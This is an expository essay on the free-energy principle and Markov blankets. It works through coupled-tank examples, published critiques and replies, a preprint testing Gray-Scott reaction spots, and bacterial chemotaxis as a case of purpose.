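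Suppose an animal in a maze can go left, with $G = 1$, or right, with $G = 2$. Without an intended end state, it goes left about 73 per cent of the time. If it can reach its intended end state only by going right, and $H$ adds a penalty of 10 for going left, it goes right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The animal does not have to imagine the whole route, because working backwards has already ruled out the dead ends.

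Friston and colleagues used this model to reinterpret a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The experimenters gave the neurons unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. A simulated culture without an end state learned to play but failed when the game became harder, and adding an end state restored its performance. Friston and colleagues concluded that the real neurons may be sentient, as the researchers define the term, but not intentional.

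The intended end state is a represented goal, because changing it alone would send the simulated animal to another part of the maze. But the researchers put the end state into the model. To show that a real mammal has one, they would need evidence from the mammal, such as a change in its brain that altered where it was trying to go.

Other proponents have revised Mayr's classes of end-directed processes by grading systems on their foresight, or how far ahead their models reach. A cup of tea has no foresight, because the rate at which it cools depends only on its present temperature and that of the room. They put evolution in the same class, because natural selection acts on the organisms that exist now. A person who adds cold milk to the tea because she expects to burn her tongue is responding to something that has not happened and may never happen.

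This is a reasonable way to distinguish planning from cooling, but it is less suited to teleonomy, which implies no foresight. If Pittendrigh's turtle has no expectations about eggs, her egg-laying scores zero on a scale of foresight, although her crawl up the beach is much more clearly end-directed than the cooling of a cup of tea.

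## Why three coupled variables can lack a Markov blanket

The derivation of the free-energy principle assumes a system that already has a Markov blanket. Friston expected blankets nearly everywhere because most things affect only their neighbours, so whatever lies between an inside and an outside should screen one from the other. Three variables coupled in a row are enough to test this expectation.

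### Three tanks in a column

Suppose three water tanks stand one above another. The top tank drains into the middle one, the middle one drains into the bottom one, and the bottom one drains away. Let $e$, $b$ and $m$ be their levels relative to the average, with $e$ as the outside, $b$ as the boundary and $m$ as the inside. Random splashes also add water to each tank or remove it, independently of the others. If each tank drains at a rate equal to its level, then

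$$\dot e = -e + \omega_e, \qquad \dot b = e - b + \omega_b, \qquad \dot m = b - m + \omega_m,$$

where each noise term has a variance of 2 per unit time.

No pipe joins the top tank to the bottom one. In a causal network, $b$ would be the blanket of $m$, because $b$ is the only direct cause of $m$ and $m$ affects nothing else.

In the steady state, the variances and covariances have stopped changing. The covariance of $e$ and $m$, for example, changes at a rate of $\mathrm{cov}(e,b) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(e,m)$, so it must settle at half of $\mathrm{cov}(e,b)$. Working through every pair in this way gives

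$$\mathrm{var}(e) = 1, \quad \mathrm{var}(b) = 1.5, \quad \mathrm{var}(m) = 1.875,$$
$$\mathrm{cov}(e,b) = 0.5, \quad \mathrm{cov}(b,m) = 0.875, \quad \mathrm{cov}(e,m) = 0.25.$$

The equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, so $e$ and $m$ are independent given $b$ exactly when their covariance given $b$ is zero. That covariance is

$$\mathrm{cov}(e,m) - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(e,b)\,\mathrm{cov}(b,m)}{\mathrm{var}(b)} = 0.25 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.875}{1.5} = -\frac{1}{24} \approx -0.042.$$

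So $b$ is not a Markov blanket, even though $e$ and $m$ do not interact directly. They remain weakly correlated given $b$, at about $-0.04$.

### What the middle tank's level leaves out

The bottom tank's level depends on how much water the middle tank has recently released, and the middle tank's present level does not determine that amount.

Suppose the top tank is one unit above its average while the middle tank is at its average. Water is running into the middle tank faster than usual, so its level has probably been rising. One unit of time ago, it was on average about 0.07 below normal. The bottom tank was receiving less water than usual at that time, and its level is still, on average, 0.05 below normal. So even when we know the middle tank's present level, knowing the top tank's level helps us estimate the bottom tank's.

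If we had a complete record of the middle tank's past levels, knowing the top tank's level would not help us infer the bottom tank's. But the blanket condition in the derivation concerns the states at a single moment. In the 2022 version of the theory, which uses whole paths, we could condition on the record instead.

How far $b$ is from being a blanket depends on how strongly the variables affect one another. If $b$ responds to $e$, and $m$ to $b$, with strength $c$ instead of 1, the covariance of $e$ and $m$ given $b$ is $-c^4/(16 + 8c^2)$. This is about $-0.003$ when $c$ is 0.5 and $-0.33$ when $c$ is 2. With weak enough coupling, $b$ is a blanket for most practical purposes.

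### Equal couplings in both directions

Now put the tanks side by side and join each to its neighbour with a pipe, so that water can flow either way. Let the two outer tanks also drain away slowly. With suitable pipes and drains,

$$\dot e = -e + \tfrac12 b + \omega_e, \qquad \dot b = \tfrac12 e - b + \tfrac12 m + \omega_b, \qquad \dot m = \tfrac12 b - m + \omega_m.$$

The couplings are a half because, with couplings of 1 in both directions, the three variables would drive one another up without limit.

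Each variable now moves down the slope of a single function, which is also the surprisal, apart from a constant:

$$\mathfrak I = \tfrac12(e^2 + b^2 + m^2) - \tfrac12 eb - \tfrac12 bm.$$

No term of $\mathfrak I$ contains both $e$ and $m$, so for any fixed $b$ the density $e^{-\mathfrak I}$ splits into a factor that depends on $e$ and a factor that depends on $m$, which is the blanket condition. The covariances give the same result. Since $\mathrm{cov}(e,m) = 0.5$, $\mathrm{cov}(e,b) = \mathrm{cov}(b,m) = 1$ and $\mathrm{var}(b) = 2$, the covariance of $e$ and $m$ given $b$ is $0.5 - 1 \times 1/2 = 0$.

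The past still matters, but its effects on $m$ cancel when the couplings are equal. If $e$ is high and $b$ is average, then $b$ was probably above average a little earlier, which would have raised $m$. But splashes have probably lowered $m$, since a low $m$ draws water out of the middle tank and helps explain why $b$ is not higher.

However, unlike living things, a system of this kind is in equilibrium, and a film of it would look the same run backwards.

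### Two definitions of a blanket

The mismatch between direct influence and statistical independence also occurs in systems other than the tanks. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) pointed out that proponents of the principle had used each to define a blanket, and proved that neither definition implies the other.

One counterexample has an external, a sensory, an active and an internal variable. The external and internal variables do not affect each other, the external variable does not affect the active one, and the internal variable does not affect the sensory one. Every permitted influence has a strength of $-2/3$. The external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables, so the sensory and active variables do not form a Markov blanket.

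In another example, the external and internal variables affect each other directly, with a strength of about $-0.08$, while most of the other influences have a strength of $-1/2$. The direct influence happens to cancel the dependence that the rest of the system produces, so the blanket condition holds exactly. This is a problem for using blankets to find the boundaries of things, because two variables can have a perfect statistical boundary between them and still affect each other directly.

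Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in the step from blankets to inference. In the 2013 argument, $q$ is the distribution over external states that the internal states supposedly encode. Friston reasoned that its divergence from the true distribution has no slope in the internal and active directions, and concluded that the two distributions are equal. Biehl and colleagues tested this on a symmetric chain of four variables with couplings of a half, which has an exact blanket. Given the blanket, the external variable follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on half the sensory variable $s$. If we choose $q$ to be a bell curve of the same width with a fixed centre $c_0$, the divergence is

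$$D = \tfrac12\left(c_0 - \tfrac12 s\right)^2.$$

This does not depend on the internal or active variables, so its slope in those directions is zero. But with $c_0 = 10$ and $s = 0$, the divergence is 50, and the "belief" is badly wrong.

Later versions of the theory avoid this problem by linking $q$ to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues observe that this state depends only on the blanket, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. They therefore question whether the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode beliefs. They leave open whether the principle can be repaired.

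In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston and two colleagues replied that the principle applies only to blankets that arise because many direct influences are missing, and acknowledged that early formulations had not made this explicit. They said the counterexamples applied to one way of writing the flow, not to the assumptions of the argument. Their reply defends a narrower principle but does not show that missing influences are enough to produce a blanket.

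### How special the couplings have to be

Markov blankets might still be common even if they are not guaranteed. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) looked for them in linear systems whose parts affect one another only weakly.

If the boundary drives both the outside and the inside with strength $c$, and there are no other couplings, the covariance of outside and inside given the boundary is exactly $c^2/4$, whereas a Markov blanket requires it to be zero. The covariance remains because both are still responding to the boundary's past, which cannot be recovered from its present value. With $c = 1$, it is six times the size of the conditional covariance in the column of tanks.

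Aguilera and colleagues derived the general result for weak couplings. Let $H$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in $H$ is zero. With one variable of each kind and noise of the same strength as before, the entry for the external variable $\eta$ and the internal variable $\mu$ is approximately

$$H_{\eta\mu} \approx -\tfrac14\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}\right),$$

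where $C_{\mu s}$ is the strength with which the sensory variable $s$ affects $\mu$, $a$ is the active variable, and so on. There is no blanket, therefore, if a sensory or active variable affects both sides, unless the two products happen to cancel. If the first product is 0.01, the second has to be $-0.01$. In the column of tanks the boundary does not affect the outside, so both products are zero and only a much smaller dependence remains.

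Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in a "very narrow space of parameters", but they give no percentage. Biehl and colleagues give an idea of how narrow it is. In the family that contains their first counterexample, once one of the two coupling strengths is fixed, only a few isolated values of the other produce a blanket. Strengths chosen at random from a continuous range would therefore almost never produce one.

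The derivation also needs the circulating part of the flow, $Q$, not to link the different kinds of variable. Otherwise the average flow of the external variables does not simply follow the slope of free energy. For weak couplings,

$$Q_{\eta a} \approx \tfrac12\left(C_{\eta a} - C_{a\eta}\right).$$

By definition, the outside does not directly affect an active variable, so $C_{a\eta} = 0$. The circulation can then vanish only if $C_{\eta a}$ is also zero, which means the active variable does not directly affect the outside. By the same reasoning, the sensory variable cannot directly affect the inside.

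The remaining possibility is a chain from the outside to the senses, from the senses to the active variables, and from those to the inside. In an animal built like this, light would affect the eyes, the eyes would affect the muscles, and only the muscles would affect the brain. Each influence would also need an equal influence in the opposite direction. Biehl and colleagues arrived at the same chain without assuming that the couplings are weak, and they doubt that its middle links should be called "sensory" and "active".

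This result seems to me the most damaging for a theory of living things, because perception and action are not symmetrical. A cell's receptors respond to sugar in the water without having an equal effect on the sugar.

### The average of a flow and the flow of an average

The inside can also track the outside without a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that many linear systems have a map from the most likely internal state to the most likely external one, whether or not they have a blanket. In the column of tanks, the most likely external level $e$ is $b/3$ and the most likely internal level $m$ is $7b/12$, so the first is always $4/7$ of the second.

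The next step in the derivation concerns how these most likely states change. Some papers on the principle treat the average rate of change of the external states, given the blanket, as if it were the rate of change of their average. Aguilera and colleagues use an external variable $y$ and a blanket variable $b$ to show the difference:

$$\dot y = -y + 1.2b + \omega_y, \qquad \dot b = -y - b + \omega_b.$$

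In the steady state, the most likely $y$ for any given $b$ is $b/21$, which is about 0.05 when $b = 1$. Averaged over all the occasions when $b = 1$, $y$ increases at a rate of $-0.05 + 1.2$, or about 1.15. But the most likely $y$ is tied to $b$, which is falling on average, so the most likely $y$ decreases at a rate of about 0.05. The average flow of $y$ therefore points away from the centre even though the most likely $y$ moves towards it. Left alone, the whole system spirals in to the centre.

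In simulations with more variables, Aguilera and colleagues compared the actual path of the most likely external state with the path predicted by the averaged flow. The two diverged even when the noise was very small, because the prediction accumulated random errors.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the two quantities differ. They trace the confusion to unfortunate notation in a 2020 paper, and say that the principle concerns only the average flow and never required the two to be equal. They also correct Aguilera and colleagues: the principle says only that the slopes of free energy for internal and external states are related and share a resting point, not that external states descend the slope.

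Two flows related in this way can still look quite different. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel point out that rotating each arrow by 90 degrees turns a flow that leads straight to the centre into one that circles it forever.

Their reply establishes what the principle claims but doesn't show that the claim is informative. Aguilera and colleagues had already considered the weaker reading, in which a system only appears to perform inference on average. The example with $y$ and $b$ counts against that reading too, because someone who knew only the average flow at $b = 1$ would expect $y$ to keep moving away from the centre.

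### When missing influences do produce a blanket

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that missing influences do not guarantee a blanket and work out exactly when they produce one. For a linear system, the influences $J$ satisfy $J = (Q - \Gamma)H$. In the column of tanks, $m$ does not affect $e$, so $J_{em} = 0$, and this gives

$$H_{em} = Q_{eb}H_{bm} + Q_{em}H_{mm} \approx 0.220 - 0.183 = 0.037.$$

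A blanket exists if the terms on the right cancel, and here they nearly do. Without circulation between the different kinds of variable, all of these terms are zero, which guarantees a blanket. This theorem is sound, but Aguilera and colleagues found its condition very restrictive.

Heins and Da Costa also discuss the *sparse coupling conjecture*, which Friston and colleagues proposed in 2021. It holds that, in a broad class of systems, two variables are conditionally independent given the rest if at least one of them does not directly affect the other. It does not hold for every system. The middle tank does not affect the top one, but the top one fills the middle one, and the two have a covariance of about 0.38 given the bottom one. Heins and Da Costa verify the conjecture for systems in which no circulation crosses between two groups of variables, the outside and sensory ones and the inside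 and active ones. They assume that a blanket already separates the inside from the outside, so they prove that some further independences follow from a blanket, not that the blanket must exist.

In nonlinear systems, the circulation can change from state to state. The result then generally still holds if the circulation linking two variables depends only on those two. The paper suggests that this may be true of things that interact only at short range, but leaves checking it to later work.

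Heins and Da Costa reply that the rarity depends on which systems one expects to meet. In a large system where $Q$ and $H$ are mostly zeros, the products in the condition will usually be zero. Two lists of ten numbers, each with three non-zero entries placed at random, have no non-zero positions in common about 29 per cent of the time. For lists of a thousand numbers, again with three non-zero entries each, the figure is about 99 per cent.

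But if most entries of $H$ are zero, then most pairs of variables are already conditionally independent, which is close to what the argument is supposed to establish. And when things affect only their neighbours, the non-zero entries are not randomly placed but cluster among variables that are close together, including those on either side of a boundary.

### Blankets that almost hold

Another reply drops the requirement that blankets be exact. Vicente Raja and colleagues had argued that the principle cannot apply to everything because some interesting systems have no blanket. In his response, *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) says that the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel has proved the sparse coupling conjecture for systems with very many variables.

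Ramstead acknowledges that the proof uses a weaker notion, a "soft blanket" that does not completely seal off the inside. The blanket index measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and it tends to zero as the system grows. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that blankets are rare in small systems like those Aguilera and colleagues studied, but ubiquitous in large ones.

The original derivation requires the index to be exactly zero, whereas this result shows only that it tends to zero. With a soft blanket, the internal flow still depends slightly on the outside, so proponents would also have to show that the resulting errors stay small through the later steps.

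Adding more tanks below the third, even a thousand, would not remove the failure either. The first three would be unchanged, and the covariance between the first and third given the second would still be $-1/24$. A measure that averaged over all pairs in the column could still become very small, because most of the other pairs would be far apart and almost unrelated.

If the result covers nearly every large system, blankets are less useful for picking out living things. Friston had said that a candle flame has no blanket, but Ramstead suggests that soft blankets may help the theory cover candle flames.

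Finding blankets in data is also difficult in practice because the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of parts. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) avoids searching through them all by assuming that a few large-scale variables have a blanket structure and that each observed part follows one of those variables. The method allows for moving blankets, such as those of travelling waves, but it cannot test whether blankets exist because it assumes they do. Such a test has to measure how much the inside and the outside still depend on each other once the boundary is known, ideally in a system with nonlinear equations.

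## Testing for a Markov blanket in self-replicating chemical spots

The Gray-Scott reaction produces spots that grow, divide, compete for a food-like chemical and die, although its equations contain no term for a spot. If Markov blankets form wherever things affect only their neighbours, these spots should have them. Pearson's October 2026 preprint, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tests this by measuring how much the inside of a spot and its surroundings still depend on each other once the state of the boundary is known. Biehl, Aguilera and their colleagues had already shown that blankets can fail to form in small linear systems, and *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) had examined two standard models of systems far from equilibrium. Pearson knew of no earlier test on interacting structures that reproduce.

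### How the spots grow, divide and die

Two chemicals, U and V, diffuse across a flat surface. When one molecule of U meets two of V, the result is three molecules of V, so V makes more of itself for as long as it has U to use. If $u$ and $v$ are the two concentrations,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\nabla^2u - uv^2 + F(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\nabla^2v + uv^2 - (F+k)v.$$

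The terms with $\nabla^2$ describe diffusion, and $uv^2$ is the reaction rate. Fresh U enters at a rate set by $F$, and V disappears at a rate of $F+k$. Pearson used $F = 0.018$ and $k = 0.055$.

A faint trace of V dies out. Ignoring diffusion, V grows only if its concentration $v$ is greater than $F+k$, or 0.073, even where U is at its full concentration of 1. When Pearson started with slight noise everywhere, the surface went blank, whereas a surface that already had spots kept producing them.

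Inside a spot, the reaction uses up U, and more diffuses in from around the edge. As the spot grows, its middle gets further from the supply and the reaction there slows down. The spot lengthens and splits in two. Crowded spots draw on the same supply of U, and some die for lack of it. In Pearson's simulation, the spots that divided typically did so after about 1,265 time units, and those that died without dividing lasted about 555.

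### Inside, outside and boundary

A spot has no membrane, so Pearson had to decide where each one ended. His program used a fine grid and marked every point where $v$ was above a cutoff. It then found the peaks, drew dividing lines between neighbouring peaks, and rejoined any pieces that seemed to belong to a single spot. A typical spot had a radius of about 20 grid points, or pixels.

He took the inside state $I$ to be the average of $v$ in the core of the spot, and the outside state $E$ to be its average in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond the edge. He used the flux, the net amounts of U and V diffusing across the edge, as the boundary state $B$. The main run produced 96,315 observations of spots in 500 snapshots, and he checked the results against 2,500 shorter runs.

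Friston's criteria, as Pearson reads them, include two conditions besides conditional independence. One is that the boundary should change slowly compared with what it separates. The spots drift slowly, by about 3 per cent of their radius in the time a small excess of V takes to decay. But the flux changes more slowly than the inside and not more slowly than the outside, so whether the strict condition is met remains unsettled.

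Influence should also run inwards through some boundary states and outwards through others. In every observation, U flowed in and V flowed out. Pearson gives this little weight because the program identifies spots as places with a lot of V and little U, and chemicals diffuse from higher to lower concentrations.

### Knowing the flux made the dependence stronger

Pearson measured conditional independence with the mutual information between inside and outside, which is zero only if neither tells us anything about the other. Given the boundary state, it is

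$$\mathrm{MI}(I;E\mid B) = \left\langle \ln\frac{p(I,E\mid B)}{p(I\mid B)\,p(E\mid B)} \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the spots. The unit is the nat. For two variables that follow bell curves, 0.075 nats corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

The dependence between the inside and outside of a spot was 0.075 nats without conditioning on the boundary. If the boundary were a Markov blanket, conditioning on it would reduce the dependence to zero. Conditioning on the flux raised it to 0.130 nats, while conditioning on the concentrations of U and V at the edge lowered it by about a fifth, to 0.061 nats.

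Learning the flux can increase the dependence because flux is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side. Suppose those concentrations, $X$ inside and $Y$ outside, are independent and each have a variance of 1, and the flux is $X - Y$. Once we know that the flux is 0.2, we know that $X$ is exactly $Y + 0.2$, so the two concentrations are perfectly correlated given the flux. If the flux also contains noise with a variance of 1, their correlation given the flux is 0.5.

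The collider may not be the whole explanation. In this example, $X$ and $Y$ rise and fall together once we know the flux, but in the spots the Pearson correlation between inside and outside was negative both before controlling for the flux ($-0.24$) and after ($-0.19$). By that linear measure alone, the flux would seem to be a partial blanket, since controlling for it removed 38 per cent of the shared variance.

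Pearson tested more ordinary explanations for the dependence, but crowding, fluctuations across the whole surface and lasting differences between spots did not account for it. When he identified the spots by a simpler method, the flux still raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The flux lowered the dependence only among touching spots.

### A thicker boundary works, even around nothing

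Pearson then widened the boundary by also conditioning on the average concentrations in a band around the spot, and measured how much the inside still depended on a ring beyond the band. He did the same for disks of similar size in the gaps between spots.

| Width of band (pixels) | None (flux alone) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
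| Dependence for empty patches (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. With the flux alone, the value for spots is higher than the earlier 0.130 because Pearson computed the outside state slightly differently here.

A band 24 pixels wide, slightly more than a spot's radius, separates inside from outside almost perfectly, but a 16-pixel band is enough for a patch with no spot. Diffusion partly explains this. On the blank surface, a steady disturbance in U shrinks to 37 per cent of its size over a distance of $\sqrt{D_u/F}$, about 14 pixels here, whatever its cause. Concentrations also vary smoothly across the surface, so a thick band contains much the same information as the ring just beyond it.

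The band therefore does not distinguish a spot from its surroundings. The only result specific to the spots is that their influence persists over about 8 extra pixels.

### Why the spots' free energy is not evidence of inference

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. He treated the concentration outside as the hidden cause, the flux as the sensory evidence, and the concentration inside as encoding a "belief" about the outside. Averaged over 689 divisions, free energy rose as division approached and fell afterwards. One could easily describe the rise as a spot becoming increasingly surprised by its surroundings until it reproduces.

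However, free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, and the divergence was tiny, typically 0.010 nats. The curve therefore shows little more than how unusual the flux was compared with other spots. The inflow of U has to keep up with the reaction that consumes it, so it changes as a spot grows. Pearson also measured how much each spot's profile differed from the average. This measure involves no beliefs, yet it gave almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93.

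The tiny divergence also does not mean that the "beliefs" were good. They differed from the overall distribution of concentrations outside spots by only 0.028 nats on average, and the flux did not shift the best estimate far from that distribution either. Two estimates that both stay close to the overall distribution will agree closely even if neither gives any information about the surroundings of a particular spot.

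Pearson mainly argues that a fit counts as evidence only if it could have failed. One can fit a free energy of this kind to almost any smooth, roughly bell-shaped data, whether or not anything is making inferences.

### What the test leaves open

The study covers one model with one choice of $F$ and $k$. It is a preprint by a single author, who used the AI model Claude extensively for the code, the analysis and the drafting.

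Averaging cannot create information, so a fuller description of the inside and outside would show at least as much dependence between them. But Pearson also summarised the boundary, using two numbers, and knowing the concentrations at every point along the edge might separate the inside from the outside much better.

The equations also contain no noise, whereas Friston's derivation starts from a noisy system with a steady-state density. Pearson relies on the chaotic motion of the spots for variation, and cannot prove that his samples represent a steady state. He also tested the boundary only at single instants. A record of the boundary over time might separate the two sides better, as a record of the middle tank would have done in the column of tanks.

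### Statistical tools and real boundaries

Even a perfect result would have left open whether a Markov blanket is a boundary in the world or only in a description of it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that work on the free-energy principle conflates the two. They distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets are named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea as a tool for working out which variables matter to an inference. Friston blankets are supposed to be the actual boundaries of cells, animals or minds. The paper compares Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to mountains and rivers.

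One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A tap from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, its blanket includes those spinal cells, because the command affects them. The blanket also includes the hammer, because it affects the same cells, and this makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary.

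The diagram is arguably too crude, because it omits the tendon that the hammer strikes and the nerve that carries the signal to the spine. If we add these, the nerve takes the hammer's place in the blanket and the hammer moves outside. Bruineberg and colleagues see this as a further problem, because the position of the boundary then depends on how much detail we include. They make a similar point about Friston's simulated soup, for which he built his table from chemical influences and left out the mechanical forces between the particles.

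Bruineberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that blankets can mark real boundaries, but they argue that showing this takes further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not provide.

### The "Markov blanket trick"

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free-energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every subject by means of Markov blankets. Once someone has drawn a blanket around anything, they can describe its inside as inferring its outside. Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

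Pearson's results partly support this charge. Every spot has a Markov blanket if the term means only an edge across which the spot exchanges material with its surroundings. If it means conditional independence, the claim can be tested, and both of the thin boundaries he tried failed the test, so not every boundary qualifies. But anyone free to thicken the boundary until it passes can find a blanket around an empty patch of chemicals, and could then describe the patch as having beliefs. Pearson kept flux as his main boundary variable, even after the concentrations at the edge had done better, because he did not want to choose the variable by its results.

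Ramstead replied that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but has a flawed premise. Another defence is to accept blankets that hold only approximately, which Pearson credits to Sakthivadivel. Pearson thinks the thin boundaries leave far too much dependence to count even as approximate blankets, but that the thick band is good enough. Defenders of the principle can reasonably reply that they always expected boundaries to have some thickness, but they would still have to explain why an empty patch passes the test more easily than a spot.

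### One kind of blanket, or a continuum

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, rejects the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets. He argues that both satisfy the same definition, one in static statistics and the other in systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number whether we consider the whole numbers, where no number lies between 1 and 2, or the real numbers, where infinitely many do.

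This is a fair point about the definition, but the hammer satisfies the definition too, and the complaint was that it is not part of the patient. Ramstead's other reply answers that complaint better. He regards scientific models as useful fictions and blankets as models of boundaries, which we can improve as evidence comes in. That would make the hammer a sign of a poor model. This position is more modest than some earlier statements suggested. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others that calls its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning they concern what exists. Ramstead says that his critics misunderstood this and that the aim was always to build testable models.

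Anil Seth and two colleagues take a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that people have drawn conclusions about reality from what was only a tool, but they think the sharp distinction between tool and reality hides a range of positions in between. A scientist can start with a blanket as a statistical convenience and then add what is known about how the boundary works, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. With each addition, the model becomes a more specific claim about real mechanisms. They expect the blanket to remain useful for specifying the parts of the model that concern boundaries.

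This seems the most practical of the replies, though the added mechanisms may provide most of the explanation. The reaction and the supply of U explain why a Gray-Scott spot persists and divides, and the blanket adds little to that explanation.

### Finding a boundary that moves

Many things, such as a flame travelling along a fuse, keep their form while their material changes. Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the statistical boundary of a living agent is neither unique nor stationary. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead designed the method in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* to find moving boundaries.

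Their algorithm labels each element of a system as inside, boundary or outside at every moment. The labels can change, but an element cannot go from inside to outside without first being part of the boundary. It also looks for a few large-scale variables that summarise each group, with the inside and outside affecting each other only through the boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the summaries.

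Beck and Ramstead tested for a Markov blanket in 200 simulated flames, using the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along each fuse. The best-scoring solution labelled the burning zone as the object, with one boundary in front of it and another behind, and the labels moved along the fuse with the flame. This extends the idea, because Friston had said that a candle flame has no blanket. The variable for the outside tracked the flame's position, while the one for the inside mostly tracked the release of heat, which fits less well with the usual account of inference.

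Beck and Ramstead say that every element has a blanket at every moment, so their method does not support the claim that having a blanket makes something special. They also say that allowing blankets to move hugely increases their number. They therefore add the principle of preferring the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They deny that the chosen objects have any special metaphysical standing, and say only that good labels help with prediction and data compression.

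A system sometimes has more than one good description. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls, a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. The algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object and the rest as its surroundings. In another common solution, it labelled the stationary balls as a boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right.

By this standard, a Gray-Scott spot would probably count as an object and an empty patch would not, because someone who knows where the spots are can predict a good deal about what the surface will do next. The patch can also have a Markov blanket, so the spot would qualify because of how much it simplifies the description, not because it has a blanket.

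## The swimming bacterium and purposes of a system's own

Crowded Gray-Scott spots die when their food runs short, but a bacterium that is short of food can swim to where there is more. Biologists can follow this search molecule by molecule in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Nobody gave *E. coli* the goal of finding food, so if its swimming has a purpose, the purpose seems to be its own. Some philosophers trace such purposes to natural selection, and others to the way a living thing maintains itself.

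### How a cell climbs a sugar gradient

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight flagella, which are stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot and ends up facing a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and covers 35 micrometres, and a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. Even a running cell can veer by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, because water molecules keep colliding with it.

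A bacterium is too small to detect a difference in sugar between its two ends as it swims. As *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, it instead compares concentrations over time and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, so the cell drifts towards higher concentrations without steering.

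The cell makes this comparison using receptors in its membrane, which control an enzyme called CheA. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the flagella's motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When sugar binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often. Other enzymes then slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which returns CheA to its usual activity. The number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes it as the cell's short-term memory.

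A formula in *Haloarchaea swim slowly for optimal chemotactic efficiency in low nutrient environments* captures this kind of memory. If $c$ is the concentration around the cell and $\lambda_0$ is its usual rate of tumbling, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0\left[1 - \int_0^\infty R(s)\,c(t-s)\,ds\right], \qquad R(s) = Wk\,e^{-ks}\left[1 - \frac{ks}{2} - \left(\frac{ks}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

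Here $W$ is the cell's sensitivity and $k$ is the rate at which its memory fades. With $k$ at one per second, $R$ is positive for the last 1.2 seconds and negative before that. Recent sugar therefore makes a tumble less likely, and earlier sugar makes one more likely. The weights add up to zero, so a cell in a constant concentration tumbles at its usual rate, however high or low that concentration is. If the concentration rises steadily at a rate $g$, the formula gives

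$$\lambda = \lambda_0\left(1 - \frac{3Wg}{2k}\right).$$

Suppose the fraction $3Wg/2k$ is 0.3 when the cell swims up the gradient and $-0.3$ when it swims down. If an ordinary run lasts one second, runs last about 1.4 seconds on the way up and 0.8 on the way down.

### What the methyl groups stand for

The methyl groups could reasonably be called a representation, because they carry information about the recent past and the cell's behaviour depends on it. But they represent where the cell has been, unlike a thermostat's dial, which represents the temperature the room will reach. Adding a few extra methyl groups would make the cell tumble more until its enzymes removed them, but would not make it head for a different place.

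The cell does have a set point, but it is for the rate of tumbling, not the concentration of sugar. Once a cell reaches the sweetest part of a drop of water, its tumbling returns to the usual rate and it wanders, drifting back whenever it strays. The cell swims towards sugar because sugar makes CheA less active. If sugar made CheA more active, the cell would swim away from food, like a torpedo with its rudder wires swapped. The link between sugar and CheA determines where the cell goes, but it doesn't represent a destination, and neither do the torpedo's wires.

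The mechanism also seems too simple to contain a plan. Some models of it have as many as 158 equations, but *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that one or two can often describe the pathways that mainly control swimming.

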